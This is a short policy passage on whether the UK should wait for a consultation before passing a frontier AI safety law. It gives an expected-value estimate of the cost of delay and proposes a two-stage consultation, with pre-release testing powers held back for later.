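Whether to wait for a consultation depends on how much it would improve the law. Suppose a frontier law would cut the yearly chance of a £100 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. Leaving aside its costs, the law would be worth £500 million a year, or £5 billion over ten years. A six-month consultation would give up £250 million of that, so it would have to make the law about 5 percent more effective. That seems likely, given how much California lost through one badly chosen definition. But consultation would hardly justify a delay of two and a half years, about as long as Britain has waited since Labour's manifesto, because the law would then have to be a third more effective.

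The best route is probably to consult on the bill in two stages. In January 2027 ministers could publish draft clauses on safety frameworks, security and incident reporting, with a 12-week consultation and a separate request to developers for data. For the costlier duty of testing before release, the bill could create the power but require ministers to consult again before using it. The Act should set a start date for this second consultation, because the one originally planned had no date and never opened.
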